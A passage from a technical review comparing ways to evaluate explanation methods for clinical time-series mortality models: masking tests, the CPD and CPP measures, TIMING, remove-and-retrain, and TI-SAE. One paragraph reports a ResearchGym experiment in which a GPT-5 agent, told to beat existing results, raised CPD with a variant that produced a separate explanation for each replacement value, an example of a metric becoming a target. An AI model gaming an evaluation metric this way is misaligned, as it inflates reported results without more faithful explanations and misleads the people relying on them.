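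Enguehard also varied $\lambda_2$, the weight that pushes replacements towards zero. A larger weight mostly improved the results with zeros. This is consistent with a benefit from the match between fitting and testing, but a larger weight also prevents copying, which could legitimately improve the mask.

The results with averages are the best evidence that Extrmask's lead isn't only a product of this match. Extrmask doesn't fit its mask with patients' own averages, yet it still changed more predictions than any of the older methods when the test used them. Dynamask is designed to use averages over time, so this test should have suited it better, but it only lowered accuracy to 0.990. Extrmask therefore seems to find observations that matter to the network under more than one replacement, though its lead of 0.006 with averages is a much better guide to the size of this advantage than its lead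 of 0.025 with zeros.

ContraLSP's loss also pushes replacements towards zero, so the same caution applies to its results when masking with zeros. Liu and colleagues didn't report a version with replacements fixed at zero on MIMIC-III. They varied the weight on the whole replacement loss, which includes the contrastive part and the push towards zero. Raising this weight a thousandfold at their chosen gate penalty lowered accuracy when masking with averages only from 0.983 to 0.981.

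Image researchers have the same problem with tests that mask pixels. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Bluecher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) proposed a measure that separates the ranking of explanation methods from the choice of replacement, and they found consistent rankings across 40 replacement strategies. Until someone develops a similar measure for the mortality task, a method should at least have to outperform the others with a replacement that wasn't used to fit it.

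### The last twelve hours

Enguehard also used masking to study the mortality network itself and found that the late hours mattered most. Among the patients plotted, masking the last 12 hours reversed every prediction of death.

Replacing twelve hours changes a quarter of the record, or 372 observations, which is more than the 20% tests replace. It also removes the last data the GRU receives before making its prediction. If the gates kept 80% of the running summary at each hour, only 7% of what the network had stored by hour 36 would remain after hour 48. Twelve hours of unremarkable values could then erase most of the information about a patient's earlier illness from the summary, even if the network had been using it.

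The interpretation of the reversals depends on the replacement value, which Enguehard doesn't state for this experiment. If it was zero, the last 12 hours of data looked like an average patient's, and a prediction of survival would be unsurprising. If it was the patient's own average, the result would be more surprising, because a patient who had been very ill throughout would still have looked very ill. In that case, the predictions of death must have depended on a late deterioration.

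The finding makes it more likely that late readings deserved some of the extra importance that the gradient methods gave them in the WinIT study. But the early hours could still contain useful information. If a patient's blood pressure falls in hour 20 and stays low, the reading in hour 45 also reflects that fall. Masking the late hours therefore removes information about earlier changes as well as recent ones.

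## The 2025 TIMING study: removing observations one at a time

Extrmask and ContraLSP did best when researchers masked a fifth of each patient's table at once and compared the new prediction with the old one. Jang and colleagues object that this comparison can hide large effects. If one observation raises a patient's predicted risk and another lowers it by the same amount, masking both leaves the prediction unchanged, and a method that identified them gets no credit.

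The TIMING study proposes an alternative measure, which removes observations one at a time and adds up the size of each resulting change in the prediction. On MIMIC-III, Integrated Gradients, a method from 2017, ranks near the top by this measure, and ContraLSP ranks last.

### How opposite effects cancel

Suppose a network gives a patient a 40% risk of death. High lactate adds 20 percentage points to this risk, good oxygen saturation subtracts 20, and slightly abnormal glucose and sodium values add 5 each. For simplicity, the effects are additive.

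One explanation ranks lactate and oxygen saturation first. Masking lactate lowers the predicted risk from 40% to 20%, and masking oxygen saturation raises it back to 40%, so the net change is zero. Another explanation ranks glucose and sodium first. Masking both lowers the risk from 40% to 30%, a change of 10 points. A test that compares only the first and last predictions scores the second explanation higher, although that explanation leaves out the two observations that matter most.

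Integrated Gradients is especially prone to this problem because it finds evidence both for and against the predicted class. Jang and colleagues ranked its scores for the mortality network in two ways and masked the top 10% of observations each time. When they ranked by absolute size, which mixes the two kinds of evidence, the predicted class changed for 2.6% of patients. When they kept the signs, so that the strongest evidence for the predicted class came first, it changed for 14.5%. In the same test, masking by Extrmask's scores changed it for 7.0%.

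This is strong evidence for the objection, because only the sorting differed. Integrated Gradients had already identified observations that could reverse many predictions, but ranking by absolute size hid this. The result also supports the suspicion that part of Extrmask and ContraLSP's earlier lead came from selecting evidence for the predicted class.

Accuracy after masking can still be useful. A doctor who wants to know which observations support a prediction needs the signed list, and the test rightly scores it higher. The comparison becomes unfair when one method lists the observations that support the prediction and another lists those with the most influence in either direction.

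Researchers have handled the signs of the scores in several ways. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares a measure that ranks by absolute size with one that ignores zero and negative scores. *TimeSliver* (2026) tests supporting and opposing time points separately, so their effects can't cancel out. But separate tests need signed scores, which FIT, WinIT and Dynamask don't provide.

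### Adding up the steps

The measure that Jang and colleagues propose works with or without signs. *Cumulative prediction difference*, or CPD, is

$$\mathrm{CPD}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|F(x^{\uparrow}_k)-F(x^{\uparrow}_{k+1})\big\|_1$$

Here $x^{\uparrow}_k$ is the patient's table after the $k$ observations with the largest absolute scores have been replaced. Each replacement stays in place while the next one is added. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. With two classes, a fall of 0.2 in the probability of death is also a rise of 0.2 in the probability of survival, so the sum is 0.4, twice the change in either probability.

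A companion measure, *cumulative prediction preservation* (CPP), starts from the other end of the ranking:

$$\mathrm{CPP}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\|F(x^{\downarrow}_k)-F(x^{\downarrow}_{k+1})\big\|_1$$

In $x^{\downarrow}_k$, the $k$ observations with the smallest absolute scores have been replaced. A good explanation should have a high CPD and a low CPP. For the invented patient, with two removals:

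| Observations ranked first | Net change in risk | CPD | CPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate and oxygen saturation | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Glucose and sodium | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The explanation that found the two strong observations does better on both new measures. Halving a CPD value gives the total amount the risk changed, counting rises and falls alike, which is easier to picture. This total exceeds the net change if the risk both rises and falls, and otherwise equals it.

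### Integrated Gradients and TIMING

Integrated Gradients, as described earlier, adds up the network's sensitivity to each observation on the way from a reference table to the patient's own. With the all-zero reference that Jang and colleagues use, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x)=x_{t,d}\int_0^1 g_{t,d}(\alpha x)\,d\alpha$$

where $g_{t,d}$ is the sensitivity of the predicted class's probability to that observation. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the whole table grows from zeros, the average patient in standardised data, to the patient's real values.

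Averaging the sensitivity along the path matters because its value at the end can be misleading. When a network assigns 99% probability to an outcome, a small change in lactate may hardly change the prediction, even if lactate is the reason the probability is so high.

For example, suppose a network starts with a score of −2, adds 3 for a patient's high lactate, and subtracts 1 for good oxygen saturation. It then converts the score into a probability of death with the logistic function. The average patient scores −2, a risk of 12%, and this patient scores 0, a risk of 50%. When explaining the risk of death, Integrated Gradients divides the 38-point difference in proportion to each feature's contribution to the score. Lactate gets +57 points and oxygen saturation gets −19, which add up to 38.

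Jang and colleagues see two weaknesses in this method for time series. First, all the values shrink together, so the relationships between them stay the same. If lactate doubled over six hours, it still doubles at every point on the path, and the method never measures the effect of removing one reading while its neighbours remain. Second, the scaled-down tables may be unlike the data the model was trained on. This seems less serious for standardised patient data, where halving the values in a table makes it look like a patient with milder abnormalities.

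Their method, TIMING (Temporality-Aware Integrated Gradients), keeps random parts of the table at their real values while the rest grows from zero. If $M_{t,d}$ is 1 for an observation that grows and 0 for one that stays fixed, the score for one pattern $M$ is

$$x_{t,d}\,M_{t,d}\int_0^1 g_{t,d}\big(\alpha\,(M\odot x)+(1-M)\odot x\big)\,d\alpha$$

TIMING averages this over the patterns in which the observation grows. By default, it fixes 50 randomly placed segments, each covering 10 to 48 consecutive hours of one feature. The segments can overlap, and together they usually cover more than half of the table. The practical version draws a new pattern at every point on the path instead of repeating the whole calculation, and takes about 0.04 seconds per patient. TIMING loses one useful property of Integrated Gradients, that the scores must add up to the difference between the two predictions.

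### Results on the mortality task

Jang and colleagues explained a GRU with 200 hidden units and replaced observations with zeros. These results are for selected methods, with standard errors over five cross-validation runs. Higher CPD and lower accuracy count as better.

| Method | CPD, 50 removals | CPD, 100 removals | Accuracy, 20% masked at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 ± 0.021 | 0.505 ± 0.029 | 0.975 ± 0.002 |
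| Integrated Gradients | 0.342 ± 0.021 | 0.469 ± 0.030 | 0.974 ± 0.001 |
| GradSHAP | 0.327 ± 0.021 | 0.447 ± 0.030 | 0.975 ± 0.002 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 ± 0.007 | 0.281 ± 0.009 | 0.932 ± 0.005 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 ± 0.002 | 0.079 ± 0.004 | 0.974 ± 0.002 |
| WinIT | 0.020 ± 0.001 | 0.038 ± 0.002 | 0.989 ± 0.001 |
| FIT | 0.015 ± 0.001 | 0.032 ± 0.002 | 0.991 ± 0.001 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 ± 0.001 | 0.028 ± 0.002 | 0.921 ± 0.006 |

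Removing TIMING's first 50 observations changed the predicted risk by a total of about 18 percentage points for the average patient. For ContraLSP, the total was less than one point. Yet ContraLSP changed the most predictions when 20% of the table was masked at once.

Cancellation can't fully explain this contrast, because the total movement must be at least as large as the net change. With 20% masked, ContraLSP lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 12.7 points. With 10% removed step by step, its CPD was 0.051, so the total movement was only about 2.6 points. At least ten of the 12.7 points must therefore have come from the second half of its selection, roughly the observations ranked 155th to 307th. If the selection were ordered by importance, most of the drop would have come from the first half.

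ContraLSP's low CPD is probably due to tied scores. The method pushes its scores towards 0 or 1, so the order within the marked observations may be nearly arbitrary. If the code breaks ties by position in the table, it removes the earliest hours first, and those may have little effect on the GRU's state by hour 48. In that case, the low CPD is a fair criticism of ContraLSP as a ranking, but weak evidence about whether the marked observations matter as a group.

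The contrast is even larger for a convolutional network. With 20% masked, accuracy was 0.583 for ContraLSP and 0.874 for TIMING, so ContraLSP's masking changed the predicted class for over 40% of patients. But after 50 removals, CPD was 0.132 for ContraLSP and 1.173 for TIMING.

Jang and colleagues also plotted CPP and found that removing observations that the mask-based methods ranked as unimportant could change the predictions considerably. They conclude that these methods tend to give zero importance to evidence against the predicted class. This fits how Extrmask preserves a prediction, since it can often leave out opposing evidence without changing the predicted class.

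TIMING's lead over Integrated Gradients is less secure, because the gap of 0.024 is about the size of the standard error on either result. Much of that error probably comes from differences between the five networks, which affect both methods alike, so TIMING may still have been ahead in most runs. The lead also depends on TIMING's settings. CPD ranged from 0.345 to 0.366 across the twelve combinations that Jang and colleagues report, and the default scored highest. With the worst combination, TIMING was practically level with Integrated Gradients.

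### What happens without zeros

When Jang and colleagues replaced removed values with each patient's average over time, CPD after 50 removals was 0.177 for TIMING and 0.172 for Integrated Gradients, each with an error of 0.011. This difference is too small to distinguish from chance. TIMING had a larger advantage on simulated boiler faults, where it scored 1.259 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.759 with 10% of the values replaced by averages.

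Gradient methods as a group still scored higher than the other methods on MIMIC-III when averages were used as replacements. With 10% of observations replaced, TIMING and GradSHAP both scored 0.250 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.243, compared with 0.154 for Extrmask and 0.048 for ContraLSP.

Like Extrmask, Integrated Gradients benefits from testing with zeros, because its path starts from zeros. TIMING matches the test even more closely because its path mixes real values with values near zero, as a partly masked table does. This could be why TIMING's lead was larger with zeros.

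*Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) tests a different replacement, the previous value. All three TIMING authors also worked on this paper, which adopts CPD but argues against using zeros or averages with it. On MIMIC-III, CPD (in thousandths) was 28.12 with zeros, 14.85 with averages and 12.98 with the previous value. Kim and colleagues also used a generative model to measure how unusual the altered tables were. The error was 0.840 with zeros, 0.222 with averages and 0.093 with previous values. They conclude that zeros exaggerate the effect of masking by creating unrealistic patients. That is probably part of the explanation, but zeros also remove more information, since the previous value often nearly equals the one it replaces.

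Kim and colleagues therefore used the previous value in their main comparison. Their task was different in that an LSTM repeatedly predicted whether a patient would die within 24 hours, and the methods had to explain how the prediction changed from one hour to the next. They also introduced SWING, which resembles Integrated Gradients but starts from the patient's own data one hour earlier. Results are in thousandths.

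| Method | CPD, 50 highest-ranked | CPP, 50 lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 |
| Extrmask | 16.66 | 29.91 |
| TIMING | 14.99 | 31.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.42 | 33.55 |
| ContraLSP | 12.88 | 41.62 |

WinIT and Extrmask both beat TIMING here, although they were far behind it in the mortality test that replaced removed observations with zeros. The new task could explain some of the reversal, but the choice of replacement probably matters a good deal. WinIT's forecasts are often close to the previous value. SWING also starts from earlier readings, so the winning method again closely matches the replacement used in the test.

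However, using previous values doesn't always favour WinIT. On a sepsis dataset from several hospital systems, TIMING scored 2.73, Integrated Gradients 2.68, WinIT 1.86 and Extrmask 1.16.

For every method in the table except SWING, removing the 50 lowest-ranked observations unexpectedly changed the output more than removing the 50 highest-ranked. The same was true of the nine other methods Kim and colleagues tested. By this measure, reversing these rankings would have improved them. The result may arise because some features, such as height, seldom change. A method can rank such a feature highly, perhaps correctly, but replacing its value with the previous one has no effect.

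There is little independent evidence on SWING so far. Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) compared it with four other methods in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, using 50 temperature cases from a simulated data centre. Their perturbation test did not support the claim that SWING is better, though they used their own implementation of it.

### How the order of removal affects CPD

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that a signed method could inflate its CPD by alternating between positive and negative observations. Alternating wouldn't help if effects simply added up, as they did for the patient with the 40% risk. But networks usually turn a score into a probability with the logistic function, which is steep near 50% and flat near 0% and 100%, so the same change in score changes the probability more near 50%.

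Suppose two observations each add 2 to a patient's score and two others each subtract 2, giving a score of 0, or a risk of 50%. All four have the same absolute importance, so any order is a correct ranking.

| Order of removal | Risk after each step, starting from 50% | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive, then both negative | 12%, 2%, 12%, 50% | 1.93 |
| Alternating | 12%, 50%, 12%, 50% | 3.05 |

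Alternating keeps the risk on the steep part of the curve and raises CPD by more than half, without finding anything new. Jang and colleagues ask researchers not to use signs to manipulate the order. This is sensible, but readers can't tell from a CPD value whether researchers complied. A method's CPD could also be higher because its order happens to alternate, even if nobody manipulated it.

CPD can also be too insensitive to order. If lactate changes the risk by 20 points and glucose by 5, and the effects add up, CPD after two removals is 0.5 whichever comes first. Kim and colleagues therefore also average CPD over all the shorter lists of removals, which gives 0.325 with lactate first and 0.175 with glucose first. Because CPD uses only the ranking of the scores, they also report the correlation between the size of each observation's score and the change caused by removing that observation.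 On the task in the table above, this correlation was 0.17 for Integrated Gradients, 0.19 for TIMING and 0.40 for SWING, so the scores of the first two were a poor guide to the size of the effects.

An experiment with AI agents shows what can happen when CPD becomes a target. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave a GPT-5 agent the data and evaluation code from the TIMING study, but not the method, and told it to improve on the existing results. The main task was to explain a network that recognises physical activities from body sensors.

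In one of three runs, the agent used a variant of Integrated Gradients that set negative scores to zero, smoothed the rest, and calculated a separate explanation for each replacement value. It reached a CPD of 0.589 with averages as replacements, well above TIMING's 0.463. With zeros, it reached 0.525, below both TIMING (0.602) and ordinary Integrated Gradients (0.573). Separate explanations may raise CPD, but they are harder to interpret as an account of the network, which relies on the same observations whichever replacement the test uses. The other two runs scored only 0.357 and 0.180 with averages, so this approach did not reliably raise CPD.

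### When the true inputs are known

On simulated data, researchers can compare CPD with the inputs that determined the labels. These results from Jang and colleagues are for Switch-Feature, where a hidden switch decides which of three features matters at each step. CPD covers the top 10% of observations.

| Method | CPD | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.434 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.196 | 0.918 | 0.433 |
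| Extrmask | 0.174 | 0.978 | 0.745 |
| ContraLSP | 0.158 | 0.970 | 0.851 |
| Dynamask | 0.069 | 0.362 | 0.754 |

Extrmask and ContraLSP recover the true inputs best but have lower CPD than the gradient methods. Jang and colleagues respond that a network may not have learned to use the true inputs. That is possible, but it doesn't show that this network relied on other inputs.

Another, simpler reason the measures may disagree is that CPD can give higher scores to explanations that list large values first. Each sequence has 300 observations, of which 100 are marked as true inputs, and CPD tests only the first 30 on an explanation's list. If the test replaces values with zero, removing a true input of 1.5 will usually change the prediction more than removing one of 0.2. Integrated Gradients multiplies each sensitivity by the observation's value, so it tends to put large values first. ContraLSP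 gives similar scores to most of the inputs it marks, so its first 30 could all be correct and still include many small values. This scoring also partly explains its high recall, because the recall measure increases when scores are close to 1.

One could test the reply by calculating CPD for the true inputs, starting with those furthest from zero. If they scored higher than TIMING's selection, the network would be using them, and TIMING would have missed some of the most influential ones. If they scored much lower, the network would probably be relying on something else.

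The conflict doesn't appear everywhere. On the State data, LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around each input, had both the highest precision (0.944) and the highest CPD (0.163). Extrmask scored poorly on both (0.557 and 0.055). On Switch-Feature, Dynamask also scored low on both.

TIMING's high CPD on Switch-Feature isn't stable either. When Kim and colleagues used the previous value as the replacement and explained changes in an LSTM's predictions, TIMING had the lowest CPD of the six methods they compared, at 0.419. Integrated Gradients scored 0.464 and SWING 0.536.

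Researchers have not agreed to replace known features with CPD when testing explanations. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) still uses known features as the correct answer on simulated data.

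## Retraining the model after features are removed

Every masking test so far uses the change in the network's prediction as evidence about the masked observations, even though the altered record may not resemble any real patient's.

A patient in severe shock might have very low blood pressure and heart rates of 138, 141 and 140 in hours 39 to 41. If hour 40 is masked with a normal rate of 85, the recorded heart rate falls by 53 beats a minute and then rises by 55, while the blood pressure stays the same. The training data probably contained no such record. Suppose the network has learned to add half a point of risk for every beat in the largest hour-to-hour change, because real jumps often accompany a crisis. Masking hour 40 then raises the predicted risk by 26 points, although the original reading contributed at most 1.5. Masking almost any other hour would have a similar effect, so the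 size of the change is very weak evidence of how much hour 40 mattered to the prediction.

*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* calls such out-of-distribution inputs a critical flaw of explanations based on masking. The problem probably gets worse as researchers mask more of the record, and some tests in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* masked up to 60% of each patient's data.

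### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy called *remove and retrain*, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR trains a new network on data that contain the same replacement values as the test, so the test no longer introduces values that were absent from training.

For the mortality task, researchers would first train a network and use the explanation method to score the importance of every observation for every patient in both the training and test data. They would replace each patient's highest-scoring 10% of observations with a fixed value, such as the feature's average, then train a new network from scratch on the altered training data and measure its AUROC on the altered test data. They would repeat this for larger fractions, and again with a random ranking. If the explanation is good, removing the observations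 it ranks highest should lower AUROC faster than removing observations at random.

Hooker and colleagues tested image classifiers, training five new networks for each explanation method and each fraction of pixels removed. The original network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was 76.68%. It fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images therefore remained. The original network's accuracy probably fell largely because the altered images were unfamiliar, although that network may also have relied on pixels that the new networks learned to do without.

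Almost any explanation would have looked successful on the original network without the random ranking for comparison. After retraining, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients did no better than random removal, and often worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients from several noisy copies of an image, did much better than random removal.

*NVExplain* (2026) tested forecasting models without retraining them and included a random ranking, which attention weights scored below on two of four datasets. But a random ranking can't fully correct for the model's unfamiliarity with masked inputs, because some explanations lead to more unusual records than others. Random masking scatters replacements across a patient's table and creates many sudden jumps, while masking one continuous run of values creates at most two.

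### Mortality models on MIMIC-IV

Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021), in *MIMIC-IF*, applied ROAR to networks that predict death in hospital from the first 24 hours of data. They used 43,005 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV and 164 features, or 3,936 observations per patient. The networks' AUROCs ranged from 0.901 to 0.955, well above the roughly 0.8 in the MIMIC-III studies. One reason may be that the features include 33 conditions taken from diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign after a stay ends.

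Meng and colleagues compared eleven explanation methods with a random ranking and, for one network, with its attention weights as well. They replaced from 10% to 100% of each patient's observations, in steps of 10 percentage points, with the corresponding feature's average over the training data. They did this in both the training and test sets and retrained the network each time.

The table shows the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average AUROC over all the fractions removed. Lower values are better. The table covers a selection of methods and the four networks that use hourly data. IMV-LSTM is the network with attention weights.

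| Ranking used for removal | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.915 |
| Occlusion | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.917 | 0.920 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.863 |
| Attention weights | – | – | – | 0.892 |
| Feature ablation | 0.811 | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| ArchDetect | 0.774 | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.805 |

Random removal did little damage. The LSTM's AUROC was 0.938 with nothing removed and must be 0.5 with everything removed, so an average of 0.909 means that it stayed high until nearly all the data were gone. Repetition in the data helps explain this. Age, for example, is recorded 24 times per patient, and after 90% of the table is removed at random, at least one of those 24 values remains for about 92% of patients.

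ArchDetect did best on every network. Meng and colleagues conclude that its ranking is the most reasonable of those they tested, but its formula gives it an unusual advantage. It starts from a table of zeros, inserts a single observation and measures how much the output changes per unit of that observation:

$$A_{t,d}=\left(\frac{F(\text{zeros with } x_{t,d}\text{ inserted})-F(\text{zeros})}{x_{t,d}}\right)^2$$

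ArchDetect's formula scores a value without using the rest of the patient's record. If the network responds roughly in proportion to a single value, every patient gets nearly the same scores, and ROAR removes nearly the same observations from everyone. The retrained network then can't learn to use those observations from any patient. If a method ranks lactate first only in patients with high lactate, the other patients' lactate values stay in the data, and the retrained network can still learn from them. ArchDetect may therefore be good at finding which measurements matter across the hospital but explain little about why one patient received a high risk.

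ArchDetect used zeros as reference values, while methods such as Integrated Gradients used random numbers between 0 and 1, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. If the data were standardised, zero was also the replacement value in the test.

The gap between feature ablation and occlusion is harder to explain, because both methods replace inputs and measure the change in output. The difference may come from the size of the blocks of neighbouring observations that occlusion replaces, or from the software. Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) found in *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* that the same method can give substantially different explanations in different packages.

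Meng and colleagues also point out that ArchDetect picked similar features for different networks. Any two of the five networks shared at least 40 of their top 50 features, and any two of the four in the table shared at least 44. The researchers treat this as a sign of correctness because they assume that there is only one true set of important features. That assumption may be reasonable when asking which features predict death, but it doesn't hold when asking which features each network uses, since one may rely on hematocrit and another on hemoglobin.

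### The retrained network is a different network

The main objection to ROAR is that it judges an explanation of one network by the performance of another. Suppose the original network uses the laboratory glucose value but not the bedside one. A faithful explanation ranks the laboratory value first. When that value is removed and a new network is trained, the new network learns to use the bedside value instead, so AUROC hardly falls and the faithful explanation scores poorly.

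Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can make a correct explanation score poorly under ROAR. They argue that the reverse error is unlikely because, if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very probably informative to the original network. But suppose a record contains two redundant glucose values and the original network uses only one. Removing both would lower AUROC more than removing only the one it uses, so ROAR would favor an explanation that ranks both highly over the faithful one. ROAR is better suited to showing which observations carry information that the rest of the record can't replace.

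In their simulated example, only four of the 16 features carry the signal. They removed the other 12 first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until they began removing the informative features. They take this as evidence that retraining is needed to expose a bad ranking.

However, all 16 features share a strong source of noise, and a model can use features that contain only noise to subtract it from the others. The original linear model therefore very probably relied on the 12 supposedly uninformative features, and the fall in accuracy without retraining was a correct finding about that model. The retrained model could do without them because the four informative features were enough to cancel the noise. Its result is also correct, but it does not describe the original model.

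The new network can also learn from which values were replaced. If an explanation ranks lactate first mainly in patients likely to die, ROAR replaces their lactate with the same average value. The new network can learn that this exact number marks a patient whose lactate was dangerously high. AUROC then stays high, so the explanation gets a poor score even though it identified the right patients.

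Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed how large this effect can be in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained a network only on the positions of the pixels removed from small photographs. It classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. If ArchDetect removes nearly the same observations from every patient, their positions would leak much less information, which is another possible reason for its lead.

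No one seems to have published a retraining test on the hourly MIMIC-III mortality data. Computing time is probably not the obstacle, since the GRU is small. At TIMING's speed, explaining every patient in the FIT cohort would take about 15 minutes, though some other methods are much slower.

The closest test uses text from MIMIC-III. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) applied ROAR to eight language datasets, including clinical texts on diabetes and anemia that average more than 2,000 words or word pieces. To deal with redundancy, Madsen, Meade and colleagues recalculated the explanation after each round of removal and retraining. For example, if the retrained network switches from laboratory glucose to bedside glucose, a faithful method then ranks the bedside value first, and the next round removes it.

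On the diabetes texts, plain gradients did detectably better than random only with the recalculation. Madsen and colleagues score each method by how much further it lowers performance than random removal does, as a percentage of the largest possible gap. For an LSTM, plain gradients scored 57.4% on diabetes and 1.0% on anemia, while attention weights scored 66.5% and 7.6%. The scores differ widely even though both tasks use the same hospital's records and the same type of network, so a good result on one clinical task is weak evidence about another. Madsen and colleagues also accept that retraining evaluates a type of network and can't show whether an explanation is faithful to a particular trained network.

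### Realistic replacements without retraining

If unfamiliar inputs are the problem, a more realistic replacement might make retraining unnecessary. Rong and colleagues replaced each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They compared how eight explanation methods ranked with and without retraining. When they removed the most important pixels first, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 with a fixed replacement value and 0.84 with the neighbour average. Skipping retraining cut computing time by about 99%.

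This is good evidence that much of the disagreement comes from the replacement value. But in hourly patient data, this replacement would hide as little as the previous reading does. The shock patient's heart rate of 141 would become about 139. Using a patient's nearest real measurement, as *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* does, has the same problem.

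Simulated data avoid this conflict, because researchers know the distribution that produced each value and can draw a replacement from it. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, an early comparison of explanation methods for time series. They generated 70 datasets, typically with 50 features over 50 time steps, and shifted a known group of values up for one class and down for the other. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%.

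Many explanations were still little better than random. For LSTMs, masking by any of the methods lowered accuracy about as fast as masking at random. The methods often found the right time steps but marked nearly every feature in them. The methods that lowered accuracy fastest also tended to have the lowest precision and recall, so Ismail and colleagues warn that a steep drop doesn't show that a method found the right features. Unfamiliar replacement values can't easily explain these results. But as with the State data, the networks may not have used all the marked values.

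*Masked fine-tuning* instead prepares the network for masking before anyone explains it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trains a language model on partly masked text, then explains and tests that same model, with random masking as the reference. A mortality network could similarly be trained on records with random gaps. This would remove the mismatch between the explained and tested networks, but it can't be used to check a network already trained in the ordinary way.

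### Results that differ by predicted class

Realistic replacements may not remove the differences between predicted classes that Baer and colleagues found. They scored explanations by how much higher the predicted class's probability was after removing the least important values than after removing the most important ones, so a higher score is better. On a set of engine-noise recordings, Integrated Gradients had an average score of 0.173 for one network when zeros replaced the removed values. Their penalty for differences between classes reduced this to 0.000. Since they sampled both classes equally, one class must have scored about 0.35 and the other about zero.

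Such a difference could mean that the explanations were worse for one class, or that the test was less sensitive for that class. To investigate, the same group used simulated data with known features in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025). Each series had 150 time steps of noise with one informative stretch, which was either stronger or longer in one class than in the other.

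In seven of the eight datasets, explanations overlapped better with the informative stretch for the class with the stronger or longer signal. In six of the eight, masking scores were better for the class with the weaker or shorter signal. In one case, Integrated Gradients had overlap scores of 0.170 for the weaker signal and 0.262 for the stronger one, but masking scores of 0.551 and −0.072. The replacement values there were random noise like the background, so unfamiliar values are unlikely to fully account for the disagreement. Across datasets and classes, the correlation between the two kinds of score ranged only from −0.18 to 0.291.

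Baer and colleagues conclude that the two tests measure different things. The masking result could still be right, because a network may need only part of the stretch, such as the point where it begins. However, an average over both classes can hide a complete failure on one of them, which is another reason to report predicted deaths separately in the mortality task.

Baer and colleagues also suggest using several replacements that push predictions towards different classes. For a stable patient, researchers could insert readings typical of shock. But a single heart rate of 140 in a stable patient's record is as odd as a single 85 in the shock patient's, so they would have to replace related features together across several hours of the record, preferably with readings from a real patient.

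## The 2026 TI-SAE study: checking explanations against severity scores and clinicians

When a patient's kidneys fail, creatinine and urea rise over many hours while urine output falls. A doctor treats this as one problem, but an attribution table splits it into dozens of scores. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues introduced TI-SAE, which explains predictions with patterns of this kind, each covering a few variables over a stretch of time.

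The 2026 TI-SAE study also compared explanations with medical knowledge, using a standard severity score and a panel of clinicians. These checks measure plausibility, and some results show that an explanation can become more plausible and less faithful at the same time.

### Reading events instead of an hourly table

Most of the models in the study read a list of events, each with a time, a variable and a value. A blood test that wasn't done adds nothing to the list, so these models don't need an imputed hourly table. The exception, BAT, reads a table but ignores the empty cells.

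The events cover 135 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and intubation. The MIMIC-III data contain 28,626 stays, and the patient died in hospital in 14.1% of them. Yeo and colleagues trained five models, mostly transformers, which use attention weights to combine events from the whole record. The models' AUROCs were between 0.858 and 0.873, compared with about 0.8 for the GRUs in the earlier studies. They repeated the tests on MIMIC-IV and on two other tasks, predicting readmission within 30 days and stays longer than a week.

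### A dictionary of patterns

The main transformer turns each event in a patient's record into a list of 128 numbers, called an internal representation. The individual numbers seldom have an obvious meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild each list by combining just a few patterns from a dictionary of reusable ones.

TI-SAE's dictionary has 1,280 patterns. It rebuilds the representation of variable $v$ in hour $t$ as

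$$\hat H_{t,v}=b+\sum_k a_{k,t}\,W_{k,v}\,p_k$$

Here $a_{k,t}$ is how active pattern $k$ is in that hour, $W_{k,v}$ is the pattern's weight on the variable, $p_k$ is the list of numbers it contributes, and $b$ is a constant. Each pattern has weights on at most three variables. It can be active only inside certain time windows, up to four per patient, which have the shape

$$g(t)=\exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

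A window centred on hour 24 with a width $\sigma$ of 3 hours keeps all of the pattern's activity in hour 24, 61% of its activity in hour 27 and 14% in hour 30. These windows are the "temporal islands" in the method's name. For each patient, TI-SAE keeps 128 of the 5,120 possible windows.

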